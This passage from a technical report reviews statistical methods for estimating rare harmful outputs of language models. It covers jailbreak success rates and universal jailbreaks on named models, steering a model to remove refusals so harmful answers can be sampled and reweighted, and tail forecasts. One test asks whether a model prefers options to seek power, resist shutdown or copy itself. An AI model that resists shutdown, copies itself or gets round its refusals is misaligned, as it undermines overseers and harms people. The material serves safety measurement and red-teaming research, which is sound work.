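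P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If every attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Suppose instead that the chance starts at 0.1% and the attacker learns enough from each failure to multiply it by 1.05. The chance is then 0.16% on the tenth attempt and 12.5% on the hundredth, and the overall chance of success is about 93%. A forecast based on the first ten attempts would miss nearly all of this increase.

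Attackers can also reuse what they learn. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, so finding one raises the probability of success for all of them at once.

Timm and colleagues searched for universal jailbreaks in July 2026. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four commercial models, then 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance.

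| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided tries | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random and expert-guided attacks drew on the same pool of techniques, so the difference came from how people chose and combined them. The success rates of the two kinds of attack had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of these two models and five areas. In this test, random search was therefore a good guide to where the models were weak, but it greatly understated how easily a skilled person could break them.

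Finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random combinations puts their share below about 0.3%, but the pool contained more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still be universal jailbreaks. Some could also have been missed through grading errors. If the grader missed one harmful answer in five, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 72% and fail to qualify.

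More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A model that does well against a fixed list of attacks can therefore still fail against an attacker who adapts.

### Expert effort as a measure

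Some testers report how long experts need to break a model's safeguards instead of reporting a success rate. The experts can try any method and switch when one fails, so the measured time reflects their adaptation.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models, released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

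The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article from May, reports that the institute's experts needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, the leader of that team said jailbreaks took around 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. Some kinds of request took only about 10 minutes because companies had concentrated their defences on a subset of misuse, so a single figure for a whole model can overstate the time needed for less defended kinds.

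Converting effort into a probability requires strong assumptions. If discoveries come at a constant rate and take an average of m hours, the probability of at least one discovery in h hours of work is 1 − e^(−h/m). Suppose 100 people each spend an hour attacking a model, and each makes progress as fast as the experts. If the average is six hours, someone will almost certainly succeed. If it is 40 times longer, or 240 hours, the probability is 34%. A large improvement in safeguards can therefore greatly reduce the risk but still leave it substantial when many people are trying.

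The average is hard to measure. Under the same assumption, one success after six hours gives a 95% interval for the average of about 1.6 to 237 hours. If two equally robust models were each attacked once, the times taken to break them would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. Repeated trials with separate teams would narrow these ranges, but experts are scarce, and a team that has broken one model will usually start the next with better tools.

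The hours experts spend also measure only the effort needed to find a jailbreak the first time. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, other people can copy it in seconds, until the developer blocks it. To estimate harm after release, the developer would also need to know how many people are searching for jailbreaks, how quickly working ones spread and how long they last.

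## Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell and colleagues estimated the risks of the rewritten requests with importance sampling, which avoids most of the work of direct sampling. The tester samples from a copy of the model altered to misbehave often, then corrects for the alteration. Statisticians have long used the method for rare events in fields such as finance and manufacturing. Here it estimates the risk of one fixed prompt, whether an ordinary request or a jailbreak.

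### Reweighting the answers

The model under study is the target, and the altered copy is the proposal model. Let P(y) be the probability that the target gives answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the grader labels y harmful and 0 otherwise. The prompt-level risk p is the probability that the target gives a harmful answer, which is the sum of P(y)h(y) over all answers y. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged.

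p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y)

The second sum is an average over answers drawn from the proposal, so the tester draws N such answers, weights each harmful one by w = P(y)/Q(y), counts the others as zero, and averages.

estimate of p = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ)

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the proposal are harmful, and those 100 have a mean weight of 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the target, the tester would expect 0.05 harmful outputs and would find none about 95% of the time.

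This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer the target can. But a single estimate can be far off.

### Where the error comes from

The error depends on how often the proposal gives harmful answers and how much those answers' weights vary. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the variance that separates these two sources. This formula leads to the relative error below, where r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and D is the variance of the harmful answers' weights divided by the square of their mean.

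relative error = √([(1 + D)/r − 1]/N)

In the example, r is 0.2 and N is 500. The table shows how the error grows as the weights become more uneven.

| D | Relative error with 500 proposal answers | Direct samples needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 9% | about 1,250,000 |
| 4 | 22% | about 210,000 |
| 100 | 100% | about 9,900 |

The best possible proposal would give only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single answer would be enough to calculate the risk exactly. Nobody can build this proposal, because it requires knowing p in advance.

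Uneven weights are hard to avoid because the weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one for each token. Consider two 200-token answers, and suppose the proposal makes every token of the first 5% more probable than the target does and every token of the second 5% less probable. Their weights then differ by a factor of about 500 million.

### Building the unsafe model

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by activation steering, which changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They compare the average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but it also makes the proposal less like the target, so the importance weights vary more.

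Two adjustments bring the proposal closer to the target. The first is to mix the two models' probabilities at each token.

Q(token) = (1 − α) × steered probability + α × target probability

This ensures that the proposal can produce anything the target can, and that no token's ratio exceeds 1/α. If α is 0.5, the limit is 2 per token, but over 200 tokens the limits multiply to 2²⁰⁰, which is too large to be useful in practice.

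The second adjustment is to sample only from the target after the first t tokens. The ratio for every later token is then 1, so only the first t tokens affect the weight. With α = 0.5 and t = 10, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Switching early makes sense because the opening often determines whether a model refuses, but the target may still revert to a refusal after the switch.

Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, α and t by the cross-entropy method. They generate a batch of answers, picking the settings at random for each one, and weight the harmful answers so that together they approximate the target's own harmful answers. They then choose the settings that make these weighted answers most probable, by maximising:

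Σ w(yᵢ) h(yᵢ) log Q(yᵢ)

Q depends on the settings being scored, while w corrects for the random settings that produced the batch. The experimenters can therefore try another combination by recalculating the old answers' probabilities, without generating new answers. They chose the settings for the harmful requests using a tenth of those requests, then applied them to the full set. For every model tested, the chosen proposal had a lower error than proposals with other steering strengths.

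### How the estimates compared with direct sampling

The main test used the 313 StrongREJECT requests and five small open models from the repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the proposal and compared the resulting estimate with one based on 10,000 answers drawn directly from the target. Most of the estimates were close to the direct ones. In a separate comparison, sampling 500 answers per request from the proposal showed a nonzero risk for more requests than sampling 1,000 directly from the target.

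A second test covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). It used 20 harmless but leading prompts for each trait, such as a question about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus. A larger language model graded the answers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, counting only coherent answers that showed the trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination in these tests.

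Angell and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 20 times fewer samples. These figures are the ratios of the 10,000 reference samples to 1,000 and 500, so they partly depend on the size of the reference sample. The true gain could be larger for rarer harms, or the method could fail on them. The comparison also counts answers rather than computation, although mixing requires running both the steered model and the target on each token until the switch.

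Even 10,000 answers are too few to measure low risks precisely. If only one of them is harmful, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is more than 200 times the lower end, so agreement with the reference is only weak evidence of accuracy.

The comparison on harmful requests also excludes requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, that leaves only about 56 of the 313 requests. The exclusion biases the reference values upwards. A request with a true risk of one in 100,000 stays in the comparison only if direct sampling happens to find a harmful answer, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high. Some of the disagreement at low risks may therefore come from errors in direct sampling rather than in importance sampling.

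### When the proposal misses harmful answers

The most serious problem is that the proposal may rarely give the kinds of harmful answer that the target gives most often. Suppose a target's total risk of one in 10,000 comes from two kinds of harmful answer, those that comply at once and those that begin with a warning and then comply.

| Kind of harmful answer | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
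|---|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 0.001% | 20% | 0.00005 |
| Warns, then complies | 0.009% | 0.0001% | 90 |

A test of 500 answers from this proposal has a 0.05% chance of including even one of the second kind. In nearly every test, the tester would find about 100 harmful answers, all of the first kind, and estimate a risk of one in 100,000, a tenth of the true value. In the rare test that includes an answer of the second kind, the estimate would be at least 18%, or 1,800 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over all tests, but a single test almost always gives one that is much too low.

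The sample does not show this problem, because the 100 harmful answers all have the same weight and the measured relative error would be about 9%.

A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same amount of information. If 99 harmful answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is only 1.2, so the tester knows a single answer dominates the estimate. In the earlier example, the effective sample size is usually 100 out of 100, because it is calculated only from the answers in the sample. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high even when the sample misses whole groups of harmful answers.

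Very low estimates therefore deserve suspicion. Angell and colleagues' estimate for one request to Phi-4 was five in a trillion. If it came from 500 answers, the weights of the harmful ones added up to 2.5 billionths. One more harmful answer with a weight of 0.001 would have raised the estimate to two in a million, 400,000 times higher. The estimate shows that the harmful answers sampled from the proposal are extremely unlikely under the target, but there may be likelier ones that were not sampled.

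Mean squared error, the usual measure for comparing estimators, can also hide this problem. It penalises high estimates much more than low ones, because an estimate can be any number of times too high but can't be more than 100% too low. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the worst estimates were for an event with a probability of about one in ten billion, and they were consistently low. Yet by mean squared error, this event showed the largest improvement over direct sampling.

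False flags from the grader cause the opposite error. In the first example, the proposal gives harmless answers 80% of the time and the target gives them almost always, so harmless answers have an average weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer of average weight in a sample of 500, the estimate rises by 1.25/500, or 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the true risk. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed, but the grader's false-positive rate still limits how small a risk the method can measure. However, flagged answers with large weights are easy to spot, so people can check those first.

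### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Angell and colleagues need examples to build the steering direction and harmful answers to tune the proposal, and these may be hard to obtain if the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training the proposal. They repeatedly sample answers from a copy of the target model and adjust the copy to raise a substitute score that tracks the event, so training can start before the event has occurred. They also penalise the copy for departing from the target's probabilities at each token, and strengthen the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

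To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues mostly chose events whose probability they could calculate precisely, such as a particular word appearing in an answer. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model assigns a probability to that word coming next. They added up these probabilities until the word appeared, then averaged the totals over many answers, which gives an unbiased estimate even if the word never appears. They obtained reference values this way for events as rare as one in a billion, with an estimated relative error of about 1%.

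The tests used GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, each estimate used 128 answers after training. On average across these events, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the reference value.

They also calculated how many answers each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be correct to within a factor of ten, using words with between a one in 100 million and a one in ten million chance of appearing in a 50-token answer. The trained proposal needed about 1,100 answers, and direct sampling needed about 92 million. Training used another 38,400 answers, but even including training, the method was about 950 times more efficient in computing time than direct sampling.

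The method reduced the number of samples by less when the event could happen in more ways. The largest reduction was 2,090-fold when three words had to appear in a fixed order, compared with 196-fold when they could appear in any order. For one three-word sequence with a probability of about one in 10,000, the method took more than twice as much compute as direct sampling because of the training it required.

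These results show that importance sampling can work at very low probabilities, but harmful answers are harder to cover than three words in any order, and they have no obvious substitute score. Yang and colleagues suggest basing the score on a necessary step, such as the delete command in an attack that destroys data. A score that also rises on harmless uses of the command mostly wastes samples, but one that misses some ways of deleting data makes the estimates too low.

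### Reasoning models and longer conversations

Angell and colleagues ran their tests only on single answers from small models that do not write out their reasoning first. They propose two extensions but did not test either.

For a reasoning model, the proposal model would generate both the reasoning and the final answer. The grader might evaluate only the final answer, but the importance weight would be computed from the probabilities of every token in both.

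For a conversation, a second program would simulate the user. The proposal would generate the model's turns, and the weight would be the product of the ratios for those turns.

w = [P(turn 1)/Q(turn 1)] × [P(turn 2)/Q(turn 2)] × … × [P(turn n)/Q(turn n)]

Each turn's probability depends on the conversation so far. The user's turns don't appear in the formula because the same program writes them whichever model is answering. The estimate therefore applies to simulated users, and real users may respond differently.

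Long outputs are likely to be a problem for both extensions. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. D would be about 0.28 for 100 tokens, which is harmless, but about 70 billion for 10,000 tokens, which a long chain of reasoning can reach. Switching back to the target early would limit D, but the target would then generate most of the reasoning and might refuse.

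Steering also requires access to the model's parameters. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside testers usually lack it for commercial ones. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions could build the proposal by writing the first words of the model's answer and reading its token probabilities, which would require less access.

### Two ways to sample without an unsafe copy

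Other methods search for rare answers without building an unsafe copy of the model. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) selects promising partial answers as the model writes them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) takes a complete answer and repeatedly rewrites its ending.

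| Method | What it samples | Where it was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Whole answers from a steered copy | Harmful requests, sycophancy and hallucination on small chat models |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole answers from a trained copy | Chosen words and profanity on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Many partial answers at once | Undesirable outputs of a pretrained model, reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling gaps in text |
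| Dorman and colleagues | Successive versions of a complete answer | Hard-to-read and improbable text from TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo generates K answers in parallel. After each token, a learned twist function scores each partial answer. Ideally, the score is proportional to the probability that the answer would be harmful if the target completed it. The method then copies promising partial answers and drops unpromising ones, so more computation goes to answers that are likely to be harmful.

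Each step also produces an average weight, and the product of these averages estimates the total risk. For example, if three steps have average weights of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 10,000. This estimate is unbiased even if the twist function is poor, but such a function may drop openings that would have led to harmful answers. Most estimates would then be too low, as with a bad proposal.

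Zhao and colleagues offer a partial check. A normal run of the method gives, on average, a lower bound on the logarithm of the risk. If the tester also has one genuine harmful answer, drawn at random from those the target would give, a modified run that always keeps this answer gives an upper bound on average. A wide gap between the bounds would show that the method covers the target's harmful answers poorly. But if the risk is one in a million, getting that answer by direct sampling would take about a million tries. Training the twist function also works best with genuine harmful answers, although Zhao and colleagues describe ways to approximate them.

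Dorman and colleagues use a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that comes from statistical physics. The method cuts an answer at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version based on a score φ(y), such as reading difficulty. In the long run, the accepted answers follow a tilted version of the target's distribution.

tilted probability of y ∝ P(y) × e^(−λφ(y))

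The number λ controls the direction and strength of the tilt. Dorman and colleagues run chains with several values of λ, then combine the results to estimate how often each score occurs under the original model. The method needs only the model's completions, so testers could use it without access to the parameters, as long as the service lets them have the model continue a partial answer.

In their test, the chains and direct sampling each used about 400 million tokens per score. The chains reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could detect. They also found a failure in which the model repeated a syllable dozens of times, producing text that had a very high reading difficulty but was still quite probable under the model. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the estimates for the rarest scores by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues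 consider these reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

Harm is harder to target than reading difficulty because a yes-or-no grader doesn't show when an answer is getting closer to harmful. The method would need a smoother score that rises before the answer becomes harmful.

Even a helpful score may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their word events, it estimated moderately common ones accurately but recorded no occurrences of events rarer than about one in 100,000, even though they gave it 1.38 times as much computation as their own method, including training. They were testing a rival to their own method, and only on word events, but their explanation for the failure is plausible. Each step changes only part of an answer, so a chain can take a very long time to reach a different kind of answer from the one it started with.

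## Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The methods described so far estimate the risk of prompts a tester already has. After release, a model receives far more prompts than any test contains, and a few of them will probably be riskier than the riskiest test prompt. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for forecasting how risky those few will be. It measures how quickly risk rises among the riskiest test prompts and assumes the rise continues at the same pace. It can therefore forecast a high risk even when every test prompt has a low one.

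### What extreme value theory says

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record. Its central theorem, which Fisher and Tippett established and Gnedenko later formalised, is that under fairly general conditions, the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution, suitably shifted and rescaled, has a distribution that approaches one of three shapes as n grows. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial anomalies, gives a single formula for all three.

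G(x) = exp[−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)]

The number γ describes the upper tail of the original distribution.

| γ | Name of the shape | What typically happens to the maximum as the sample grows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Fréchet | Each tenfold increase multiplies it by about the same factor |
| Zero | Gumbel | In the simplest case, each tenfold increase adds about the same amount |
| Negative | Weibull | It approaches a fixed upper limit |

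As γ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution. The theorem doesn't specify which shape applies to a given model or how large the sample must be for the approximation to be good.

### The Gumbel-tail method

The tester draws m prompts from the distribution of interest, estimates the risk p of each one, and converts it to a score.

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with the risk, from −2.6 for a risk of one in a million to 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%. The score has no upper limit, so a tester can extend a line through the scores as far as they like without forecasting a probability above 100%.

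Next, the tester estimates how rare each high score is. Let S(ψ) be the share of all prompts that score above ψ. For the i-th highest of the m scores, the tester estimates S as i/(m + 1), so about one prompt in 1,000 is expected to score above the highest of 1,000 scores. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred this rule from a chart in a paper by Jones and colleagues, which does not state the rule in its text.

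If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line for high scores.

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

To see why, take a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β. The share of values above ψ is S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β). When ψ is large, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so ln S(ψ) ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β. The slope a of ln S(ψ) against ψ is therefore −1/β, which is always negative because β is positive.

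The tester fits a and b by least squares to only the ten highest scores. To forecast for n prompts, let ψ(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. By definition, S is 1/n at that score, so −ln n = aψ(n) + b. Solving for ψ(n) gives the forecast.

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this formula with ln n − b in the brackets, which is a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct version.

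Reversing the definition of the score turns the forecast back into a risk p(n).

−ln p(n) = e^(−ψ(n)) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −ln p(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. This is a power law like the one for repeated jailbreak attempts, except that n is the number of new prompts rather than the number of attempts on a fixed list of requests.

The theorem allows two tail shapes besides the Gumbel, so we need a reason to expect a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training, where a language model's average loss, which is a negative log-probability, tends to fall as a power law in the amount of computation used. Picking the riskiest of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so the negative log-probability of a harmful output on that prompt might fall as a power law in n. This is a plausible guess, but the case for the method depends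 mainly on its test results.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the prompt at the top 1% mark has a probability p of one in a million of producing a harmful output, and the prompt at the top 0.1% mark has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by one third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when rarity increases tenfold. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase reduces −ln p by a third of its remaining value.

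| Prompts (n) | −ln p(n) | Forecast risk of the one-in-n prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.8 | 45% |

The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the sign error, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%, so anyone using the method should check the formula first.

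The same line gives all three measures of a deployed model's risk. The worst-prompt risk for n prompts is p(n). For the behaviour frequency, the tester starts from the threshold and uses the line to find how rare a prompt has to be to reach it. In the example, about one prompt in 2.4 billion would have a risk above 50%.

To estimate aggregate risk, the tester simulates a deployment by drawing n risks at random, taking the common ones from the test results and the rare ones from the line. If the line in the example held everywhere, the average risk would be about 1.3 in a million. The probability of at least one harmful output would be 12% for 100,000 prompts and 74% for a million, both much higher than the corresponding worst-prompt risk. About nine-tenths of this risk would come from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts, where a test of 1,000 prompts has almost no data.

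### Tests on dangerous instructions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the information. They removed prompts that already contained a key word from the answer, because a real attacker would not know it. They measured the risk of the remaining prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before safety training.

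Estimating each risk by sampling would have taken a lot of computation, so in most of the tests p was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass to calculate. For behaviour frequency, p was the probability of the key word after the model was given the start of that sentence.

The experimenters randomly split the prompts into small evaluation sets for making forecasts and large deployment sets for checking them. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and calculates how high the maximum should be. The baseline therefore extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones. The table gives the typical error as a factor, averaged on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

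| Forecast | Evaluation prompts | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 100 to 1,000 | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, thresholds of 10% to 90% | 100 to 1,000 | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk for 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | 1,000 | 19 | 330 |

Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the Gumbel-tail method's typical error for worst-prompt risk from a factor of about 100 to about 20, but barely improved the baseline. The baseline's estimates of behaviour frequency got worse with more data. A small underestimate of the highest scores leads to a very large underestimate of how many prompts pass a threshold, and extra data on ordinary prompts did not correct this error.

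The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-prompt risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. For a safety estimate, forecasting too high is better than forecasting too low.

Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts of worst-prompt risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The higher rate of 86%, which Jones and colleagues give in their summary for general readers, applies only to forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. Each of those forecasts uses most of the 100,000 prompts for a substance, so there were at most 76 of them, one for each combination of substance and model.

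The 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten missed badly. Even if all the others were off by the full factor of ten, these would have to be off by a factor of about 2,500 on average to produce the overall error. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the charts extend down to 10⁻⁴⁰. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecast of zero would also be nearly right when the true risk is negligible.

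The probability of a single sentence is a poor measure of how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, because the model could give the same information in many other words. The sentence's probability may be far lower, and the gap may differ from prompt to prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each substance, they sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 answers per prompt where harmful answers were very rare, and measured the share that contained the key word.

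In this test, forecasts of worst-prompt risk for 1,000 to 10,000 prompts had a typical error of a factor of 1.5. (The average absolute error is 17 percentage points in the main text and 12 in the appendix.) Using the highest risk in the evaluation set as the forecast gave a typical error of a factor of 3. The most useful cases were those in which no evaluation prompt reached a risk of 50% but some deployment prompt did. The method correctly forecast a risk above 50% in 75% of these cases.

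The sampled test is closer to real use, but it would count an answer as harmful even if it mentioned the key word while refusing. The highest of many noisy estimates is also usually too high. If 10,000 prompts each had a true risk of 1% and were sampled 100 times each, the highest estimate would typically be 6% or 7%. Both the forecasts and the values used to check them contain this kind of error, so they can agree and still overstate the risk.

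### Misaligned choices and red-teaming

The method can also forecast failures that nobody is trying to cause. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, with various tones and levels of detail. They asked the model 107 two-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. They defined a system prompt's risk as the probability that the model chose this option.

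For individual questions, the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of the highest risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. Its advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the evaluation set had made the model prefer the misaligned option, which is when a forecast matters most. In those cases its error was 14 points, against 18 for the baseline. When the experimenters averaged or otherwise combined the answers to ten questions, the baseline had a slightly lower absolute error (6 points against 7). A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

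The last experiment used forecasts to plan red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. With a fixed budget, a tester could have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many attack prompts or have the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet write fewer but better ones. Across the 223 settings tested, a Sonnet prompt cost 10 to 100 times as much as a Haiku prompt. The forecasts were right 63% of the time about which model's best prompt would be riskier, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two best prompts differed in risk by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

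### How a straight line goes wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into the parts caused by random noise, by curvature in the tail, and by kinds of prompt that the evaluation set lacks.

The noise comes from fitting the line to only ten points. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score counts as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity is between one in 270 and one in 40,000 in 95% of tests. In the worked example, the riskiest test prompt could therefore have a risk from about 0.001% to 0.8%. Moving the point at the top 0.1% from 0.01% to 0.003% would lower the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 0.3%, and moving it to 0.03% would raise the forecast to 6%.

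This noise is also biased. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score in a sample is on average rarer than its assigned rank implies. Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten points, this tends to make the forecast too high, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues got more overestimates than underestimates. A different rule for assigning ranks can remove the bias but not the randomness. Averaging forecasts from many evaluation sets roughly halved the error in behaviour frequency on the logarithmic scale, but a developer able to run many evaluation sets could also have run a larger test.

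Scores whose distribution belongs to the Gumbel family may still not follow a straight line at a practical sample size. Normal distributions belong to the family, but their highest values rise by less with each tenfold increase in the sample, so a straight line fitted to normally distributed scores would forecast too much risk. If the tail is heavier than a straight line implies, the forecast will be too low.

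The most serious problem is that the test can miss a whole kind of prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that usually works on the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the scores of the other prompts don't indicate that the trick exists. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about ten prompts that use it. The forecast would then be far too low, even if the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution.

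Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts of the highest risk were too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

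These results conflict with the mild overestimates in the original tests. One likely reason is that Jones and colleagues used a single set of instructions to generate all the prompts for a substance, so the prompts were similar. Real users write many kinds of prompt, some of them rare. If this explanation is right, the original tests make the method look safer than it would be on real users' prompts.

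Jones and colleagues also assumed that the deployment prompts would come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. They hoped past conversations or a small trial release could provide representative prompts, but did not test what happens when the distribution changes. When Schwarzer and Niekum took evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from other families, the squared error became about 4.5 times larger. They also proved that a small overall difference between two distributions can cause an arbitrarily large error if the deployment is large enough.

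Realistic deployments are far outside the tested range. The longest forecast in the original tests went from 100 prompts to 90,000, a factor of 900, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that this takes only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic chart. But with each further tenfold increase, any curvature can pull the true values further from a straight-line forecast, and more rare kinds of prompt can appear. In the worked example, moving the top point by a factor of about three in either direction changes the forecast for a billion prompts from 45% to 15% or 72%.

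A developer can reduce this problem by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest refitting the line as new prompts arrive and using it to forecast how much longer the risk will stay low. Each forecast then extrapolates less far and is based on prompts from real users.

### Forecasting unseen rewrites

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast in 2026 using estimates of the probability of any harmful answer, rather than the probability of one fixed sentence. This was practical because importance sampling needs fewer answers per prompt. They put a random 30% of their 7,725 rewrites of 309 harmful requests in an evaluation set and used that set to predict risk in the remaining 70%.

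Their forecast does not use a Gumbel line. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation prompts with a risk of at most τ. If the unseen prompts come from the same distribution, the probability that at least one of n has a risk above τ is:

P(highest risk > τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of the evaluation prompts have a risk above τ, 100 unseen prompts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues report that such forecasts closely matched the deployment set at several values of τ.

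This was a much easier test than forecasting a large deployment. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, so nearly every level of risk in it had already appeared in the evaluation set. The formula also can't forecast a prompt riskier than any in the evaluation set. If no evaluation prompt exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a deployment of a billion prompts.

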